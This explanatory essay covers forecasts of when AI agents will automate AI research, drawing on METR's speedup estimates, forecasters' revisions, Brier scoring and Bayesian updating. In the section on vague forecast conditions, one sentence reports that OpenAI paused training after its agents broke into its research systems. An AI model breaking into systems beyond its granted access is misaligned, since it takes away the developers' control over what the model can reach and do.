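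### How agents can speed up research that they can't do alone

Suppose a project takes ten weeks: six for programming, two for deciding what to test and what the results mean, and two for waiting on experiments. If agents make the programming ten times as fast, the team finishes in 4.6 weeks, a little more than twice as fast. If the company left the same agents to run the whole project, they might do all the programming well but drop the best idea on the first day and produce nothing of value. Agents that more than double a company's pace could therefore still score very low on a test of independent research.

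Anthropic staff likewise told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and less by working on its own. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

An agent may need only brief help. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, a researcher might have needed only a few minutes to tell an agent to use a larger dataset before abandoning its main idea, but the rest of the work depended on that advice. The share of a project's hours that agents work is therefore a poor guide to how well they would manage alone.

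METR (2026) had raised a related objection in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR said Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Someone who watches only for agents that can replace researchers could miss a large speedup in research.

AI companies also describe agents that already do long stretches of research by themselves. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention the episode, so it is hard to tell how much people helped. The claim is plausible, since a company can check much of this kind of training with tests it already has.

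In June, Anthropic said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research. Counting decisions can mislead in the same way as counting tasks. An agent may choose hundreds of settings for a training run while a person chooses only which model to build, and the person's choice may matter more than all of the agent's. The figure shows how much Anthropic already delegates, but not that the company could do without the decisions people still make.

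### Whether full automation is still far off

If AI makes Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast, as METR estimates, taking it away would cut the pace by about 40%. Anthropic would reach the milestone of parity, where losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people, if agents alone could keep up more than 60% of the current pace. It would reach full automation by the 25% test if they could keep up more than 75%. The tests of independent research suggest that agents could not have come close to either level in mid-2026, because a company that keeps pursuing poor ideas soon stops making progress, however good its programming is.

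There is less evidence for late 2026, but it also supports the claim that current agents can't replace an AI company's researchers. In November, Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Inside OpenAI, agents still failed at most of the longer research tasks.

The claim that AI agents are many years from automating AI research has become much weaker. If full automation required four more years of progress at the old pace, it would take two at the new one, and less if the acceleration continues. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which works on well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's findings make this target harder to dismiss, although it is a company's goal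 and not a forecast.

The main doubt about such a calculation is that METR measured the doubled pace on well-specified tasks. The skills that agents lacked in the research trials, such as knowing when to persist with an idea and which questions matter, may be improving more slowly. There are signs that these skills are improving too. For example, METR placed the newer models' designs for evaluations close to its bar. But nobody has measured these skills for long enough to say how fast they are improving. The bottleneck argument doesn't help estimate that rate, because it is about how much the last human steps slow a company down, not how long it will take to automate them.

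## Stating a forecast and changing it when evidence comes

Forecasters have to commit themselves even though nobody yet knows how fast agents' judgment is improving. A usable forecast includes an event, a deadline and a probability, along with the conditions it depends on and how someone will judge the result. "Agents may automate AI research fairly soon" is useless as a forecast because its author can claim to have been right whatever happens.

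METR's staff made such a forecast late in 2025, when the longest 50% time horizon on record was under three hours. A researcher asked colleagues how long the record would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The poll was very rough, with 12 answers to one question and ten to the other. It also assumed that METR would still be reporting a similar measurement. The staff gave only about a 60% chance of a clear result, because METR had so few tasks longer than eight hours.

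This doubt proved reasonable. Faster, Please! reported that Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's scale in May at roughly 16 hours, almost exactly the figure in the question. A judge might accept that the horizon had passed 16 hours but would have no number to compare with 32 hours. METR's November 2026 tasks are longer but also cover different kinds of work, so it's unclear whether results on them should count.

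The table shows the poll alongside the main forecasts of automation. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the AI Futures Project's name for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | 50% horizon over 16 hours | End of 2026 | 68% | A comparable measurement exists |
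| METR staff, late 2025 | 50% horizon over 32 hours | End of 2026 | 29% | A comparable measurement exists |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | End of 2026 | 10% | None stated |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Parity in AI R&D | End of 2028 | 30% | No aggressive policy to slow AI |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | End of 2028 | About 26%, up from about 15% | No aggressive policy to slow AI |
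| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | End of 2027 | 35% to 65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Zvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | No collective slowdown |

Even the two forecasts of "full automation" define it differently. Cotra uses the 25% test, while Greenblatt, on the Redwood Research blog, allows a slowdown of only about 5%. A company whose agents could maintain 85% of its pace on their own would meet Cotra's definition but not Greenblatt's.

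Who judges the result also matters. When OpenAI announced in September that it had met its target of an automated research intern, it relied on its own measurements. Its definition includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but sets no success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. That figure is compatible with the announcement because an intern works under human direction, but a judge with a stricter rule could have said OpenAI had missed the target.

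Conditions can be just as vague. Until August 2026, the members of the AI Futures Project hadn't agreed whether they were forecasting what would happen or what would happen if development went as fast as was technically feasible. They then chose the faster scenario. OpenAI had just paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after agents broke into its research systems. A two-week pause probably isn't a "substantial" slowdown, and a six-month one surely would be, but the forecast has no stated threshold. To get the chance that something will actually happen, a reader also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. If an event has a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 48%.

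### What a 10% chance means

Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that several other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, found her 10% estimate a bit high. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she thought 10% was about right again.

Cotra's 10% means that if she made many forecasts at 10%, she would expect about one in ten of the events to happen. Readers may mistake it for a prediction that automation will happen, or that it won't. A government that would need a year to prepare can't ignore a chance of that size, but it would be foolish to prepare only for automation. Similarly, Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and also bad if it would fail if the crucial events came later.

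We will learn little from the year-end outcome about whether Cotra's 10% was a good forecast. Agents had not automated AI research by early December. Cotra had given that outcome a 90% chance, while a forecaster who put automation at 1% would have given it 99%. The result favours the more sceptical forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. It favours Cotra over someone who said 50% by a factor of only 1.8.

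A probability also applies to a specific period. If the 10% had been spread evenly over 2026, only about 0.7 percentage points of it would have remained by 5 December, so a forecast of 10% for 2026 would have been out of date by then. Over longer periods the probability grows, and a 10% chance in each of five years gives a chance of about 41% over the whole period. Cotra thought automation much more likely in the next three to five years than in 2026.

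### Reading dates and percentiles

When the date is the uncertain part, forecasters can fix the probability and give dates instead. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, gives three forecasters' dates for the Automated Coder milestone. The table shows the dates by which each forecaster saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that the milestone would have arrived.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% (median) | 90% |
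|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The earliest dates are within six months of one another, while the latest are spread over 40 years. Much of the probability placed on late dates reflects the chance that the forecasting method is wrong. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had made a similar correction to an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He chose 2030 because he suspected mistakes he hadn't found, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

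Subtracting one milestone's median from another's can give the wrong waiting time between them. Suppose two milestones each have an independent 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and work on the second starts when the first arrives. The median for the first is one year. The second has a 36% chance of arriving after two years and a 48% chance of arriving after 11, so its median is 11 years. The medians are ten years apart, but the median wait between the milestones is one year. Greenblatt's forecasts show the same effect. His medians for parity in AI research and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI are about three and a half years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects a wait of only about a year and three quarters.

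### The record so far

*AI 2027* is a rare case of a detailed forecast that its makers later graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70% to 90% in August.

The single figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the company's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Whether METR's 80% time horizon kept up with the forecast depends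 on which version is used. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

The total also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% when they gave each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions, which gives more weight to categories with more predictions, produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures.

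The group turns the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timetable. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and had agents automating coding around the start of 2027, so the date is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

The formula gives the end of 2027 at 65%, July 2027 at 75%, and March 2027 at 90%. A modest disagreement about grading therefore shifts the date by nine months. The formula assumes that the scenario's later stages will run late by the same proportion as its early ones, which nobody has been able to check.

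The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before automating it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and from early 2032 to mid-2030 for Lifland. One reason was that Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

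Greenblatt has also revised his forecast in both directions. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his chance of full automation before 2028, because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite possible and hadn't seen it. He saw a reasonable argument that the year's steady progress made automation by 2033 more likely, but he didn't think it outweighed the other considerations. In spring 2026 he nearly doubled his probability for the end of 2028. He admits that his numbers are unstable, and within a week he had shifted his forecast somewhat later again just by thinking about it. He still gives figures such as 26% because he expects rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse.

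It is healthy for forecasters to revise their forecasts in both directions. If they can tell which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier three times in 2026, in April, in August (slightly) and in November (by a lot). It may have been reacting too slowly to new evidence, but three revisions would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

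### Scoring a forecast

A forecast's Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a judge decides that the time horizon passed 16 hours in 2026, the METR staff's forecast of 68% scores (1 − 0.68)², or about 0.10. If the judge decides that it didn't, the forecast scores 0.68², or about 0.46. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

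The rule rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.81 when it happens and 0.01 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Saying 0% gives an average of 0.10, and saying 50% gives 0.25. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Forecasters can't change the first term, and they make the second as small as possible by saying what they believe.

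But it takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose two people forecast many independent events that each have a 10% chance, and one always says 10% while the other always says 20%. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.01 per question, but the advantage on a single question typically differs from that average by 0.06. They would need about 144 questions before the average advantage was twice its standard error.

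Forecasters seldom make that many predictions about AI, and the outcomes are correlated. If 20 questions have an average correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or 1.9, independent ones. METR's two poll questions are about the same number, and a horizon over 32 hours is also over 16. A forecaster who did well on a dozen AI questions in 2026 may mainly have guessed that AI would progress quickly that year. The scores are still useful for finding particular mistakes, such as Cotra's habit of assuming two doublings a year.

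### Revising a probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. When evidence arrives, the forecaster estimates how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then multiplies the odds by the ratio of the first estimate to the second.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. An independent evaluator then reports that AI has greatly sped up a leading company's research. The forecaster thinks there was an 80% chance of such a report by now if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The report is therefore four times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9. That is a probability of about 31%, so the forecaster still thinks the claim is probably false.

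Now suppose the company has blacked out most of the evidence, as Anthropic did, so readers can't check whether the evaluators interpreted it correctly. A misreading could hide a real speedup or suggest one that didn't happen, so for readers the two likelihoods move closer together, say to 60% and 30%. The ratio falls to 2, and the readers' probability rises only to 18%, while the evaluators, who saw everything, could reasonably reach 31%.

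A forecaster can easily count the same evidence several times. The AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano all discussed shorter timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Treating these reactions as three new findings, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the probability from 10% to 88%. But they were largely reactions to one report, so the 31% already accounted for most of the evidence they provided.

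### The surprise of November 2026

In August, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model implied less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's report suggested in November. Either something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high.

How much a forecaster should lower their trust in the model depends on the alternatives. Suppose they were 80% sure that the model was roughly right, in which case the chance of a factor of 1.7 by November was 4%. They were 20% sure that it missed something that would make AI speed up research sooner, in which case the chance was 30%. If METR's estimate were certain, their trust in the model would fall from 80% to 0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 35%.

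METR's estimate is far from certain. Suppose there was a 60% chance of such a report if the factor had really reached 1.7, and a 10% chance if it hadn't. Then the report had a 12% chance if the model was right (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) and a 25% chance if it was wrong (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1). Trust in the model would fall only from 80% to 66%, because a faulty measurement is often part of the best explanation for a result that seems nearly impossible.

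METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of as little as 1.3 or as much as 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase in either case, it would be speeding up research by a factor of about 1.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the low figure would be within his forecast.

Lifland and colleagues dealt with the surprise partly by keeping only the model's simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress as much as METR estimated. In those futures, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the speedup factor to have been only 1.2 in May.

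Filtering is the right response if the model is sound and the world has followed one of its rarer paths. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4 in 100 of the original simulated futures pass the filter, and those are extreme in other ways too. In a typical one, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September 2026. If the model was wrong about how research speeds up, these futures may have reached the right number for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions. They also tried simpler methods that don't rely on the rare simulations, and most gave dates in the second half of 2027. Those dates are a better guide than February, though several of the methods start from the same Anthropic data.

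### Sooner, and how fast afterwards

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two possibilities that many reactions to the report blurred. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research. The second, often called an intelligence explosion, is that progress will then keep accelerating until AI is far beyond human ability. Davidson strongly raised his estimate of the first, because agents were better at research than he had realised and were improving faster. He raised his estimate of the second only moderately.

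An explosion requires a feedback loop that strengthens itself even if computing power stays fixed. Better models supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more useful research, and the research has to produce better models. Suppose each improvement leads, after one trip round this loop, to another that is r times as large. An initial improvement of one unit then grows to a total of 1 + r + r² + ..., which is 2 units if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1.

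Davidson has different evidence for each link. Modest gains in the models' ability had recently brought large gains in research labour, so he now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed. He also thinks labour can raise research output more than some economists expected, because the pace had roughly doubled while computing power grew no faster than before. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit output later. He only slightly raised his estimate of how much research improves the models. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise that estimate more, because something must have made research more productive.

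The three links multiply, so one strong link isn't enough. If they had strengths of 1.6, 0.5 and 1.1, r would be 0.88 and the loop would eventually fade. Davidson thinks an explosion could still happen or not, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. A forecaster should therefore give separate probabilities for automation and for an explosion if automation happens. For example, METR's report might raise the first, for automation by the end of 2028, from 30% to 50%, and the second from 40% to 50%. The chance of both would then rise from 12% to 25%.

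### Whether forecasters should have moved earlier

Zvi thinks many of the November revisions were late corrections, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. He asks what people had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find. He also worries that some forecasters who revised their views overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

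Bayes' rule makes this charge precise. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. For the forecaster who started at 10%, the chance of a striking report was 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. The probability would rise to 31% if the report came and fall to just under 3% if it didn't. The weighted average of those two figures is 10%. A forecaster who thought such a report was 70% likely, and would move to 31% on seeing it, should have started above 10%.

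Zvi points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated in its public system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. A forecaster who expected METR to confirm that figure should have changed their forecast before the report came out.

But companies have reasons to say such things whether or not they are true, so their statements deserve a ratio closer to 1 than an outside investigation does. Kokotajlo and colleagues had given these statements a little weight in April. They argued that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the expectation of some people there was some evidence for it. Even METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. Zvi is probably right that November's changes should have been smaller and earlier, but the METR report was still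 new evidence for anyone who had reasonably doubted the companies' figures.

### What to watch for in 2027

In August a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates were not getting closer, and asked which milestones would settle the matter. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. The best observations for settling such a disagreement are those to which the two sides assign very different probabilities.

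The table compares the claim that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 ("near") with the claim that it will take longer ("far"). The chances are rough judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. The last two columns show what to multiply the odds of "near" by.

| Observation | Chance if near | Chance if far | If it happens | If it doesn't |
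|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's staff find at least half of agents' evaluation designs useful by November 2027 | 80% | 40% | × 2.0 | × 0.33 |
| The 80% time horizon on software tasks passes 40 hours by June 2027 | 85% | 60% | × 1.4 | × 0.38 |
| OpenAI's agents complete over 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help by June 2027 | 65% | 30% | × 2.2 | × 0.50 |
| Agents find a new training method without human direction, and a leading company adopts it, by November 2027 | 50% | 10% | × 5.0 | × 0.56 |
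| Anthropic's best models gain over 20 index points in the year to November 2027 | 75% | 30% | × 2.5 | × 0.36 |
| Agents still fail at half or more of a varied list of tasks published by January 2027, as of November | 15% | 45% | × 0.33 | × 1.5 |

For judgment tasks, some useful evaluation designs are likely on either view, because the newest models were already near METR's bar for such designs in November 2026. Another year with none would be more surprising. The reviewers should also grade designs by experienced people, without knowing which designs came from people and which from models.

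Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours in April 2026. At one doubling every 131 days, it would reach 38 hours by June 2027 without any further acceleration. Passing 40 hours would therefore be little reason to change the forecast, but falling well short would suggest that progress on reliability had stalled.

If OpenAI's success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks keeps rising by about three percentage points a month, it will reach 60% in June. The choice of tasks can distort this figure, so a second OpenAI measure is worth following. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If agents were on a par with people, the answer would be nearly all of it. A rise to 80% would be strong evidence of progress towards parity, although people answer such questions more boldly when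 the choice is hypothetical.

**New methods** from agents would be the most telling success, because agents have looked weakest at coming up with ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some described working ideas out in conversation with the company's coding agent. One credited the agent with key insights, and another said his own idea only worked well after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. A case would count only if a published record showed who proposed the method and who decided to pursue it. A lack of published cases would be weaker evidence, since companies often keep their best methods secret. METR's expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun is a public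 substitute. The best agent's horizon was at most $3,300 in July, according to The Decoder, and a rise to $30,000 would show that agents were finding more than small adjustments.

Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 points a year on its capabilities index, so METR's speedup factor of 1.9 implies a rate of about 26 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index, against 14 in Epoch AI's longer trend. This much smaller acceleration fits the view that Anthropic was partly catching up, though the indexes aren't identical. Anthropic now has few better models to copy, so its next year will be a cleaner test of that view. Rates of 26 and 14 points a year would produce a gap of only six points after six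 months, about as far as Mythos Preview alone was from its trend, and 12 points after a year.

The list of tasks should be written in advance and include work at which agents did badly in 2026, such as using programs with graphical interfaces and writing code for serving models. Before anyone runs an agent, the list should also set the budget, the number of attempts and the human help allowed. A list of tasks that agents could nearly do already would make the "near" view too easy to confirm.

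These observations overlap, so multiplying the ratios in the last columns would count some evidence more than once. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and the results for judgment tasks, success inside OpenAI, and Anthropic's index all favour "near". Multiplying the three ratios gives 11 and a probability of 83%. But one burst of progress from a new training technique could produce all three results without solving the harder parts of research. If the combined ratio is 4 instead, the probability is 63%.

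Disappointing results need similar care. If companies deliberately slow their development in 2027, several of these deadlines could pass without the expected result for no technical reason. The forecaster would then have to extend the deadlines by roughly the length of the delay before counting misses as evidence for "far".
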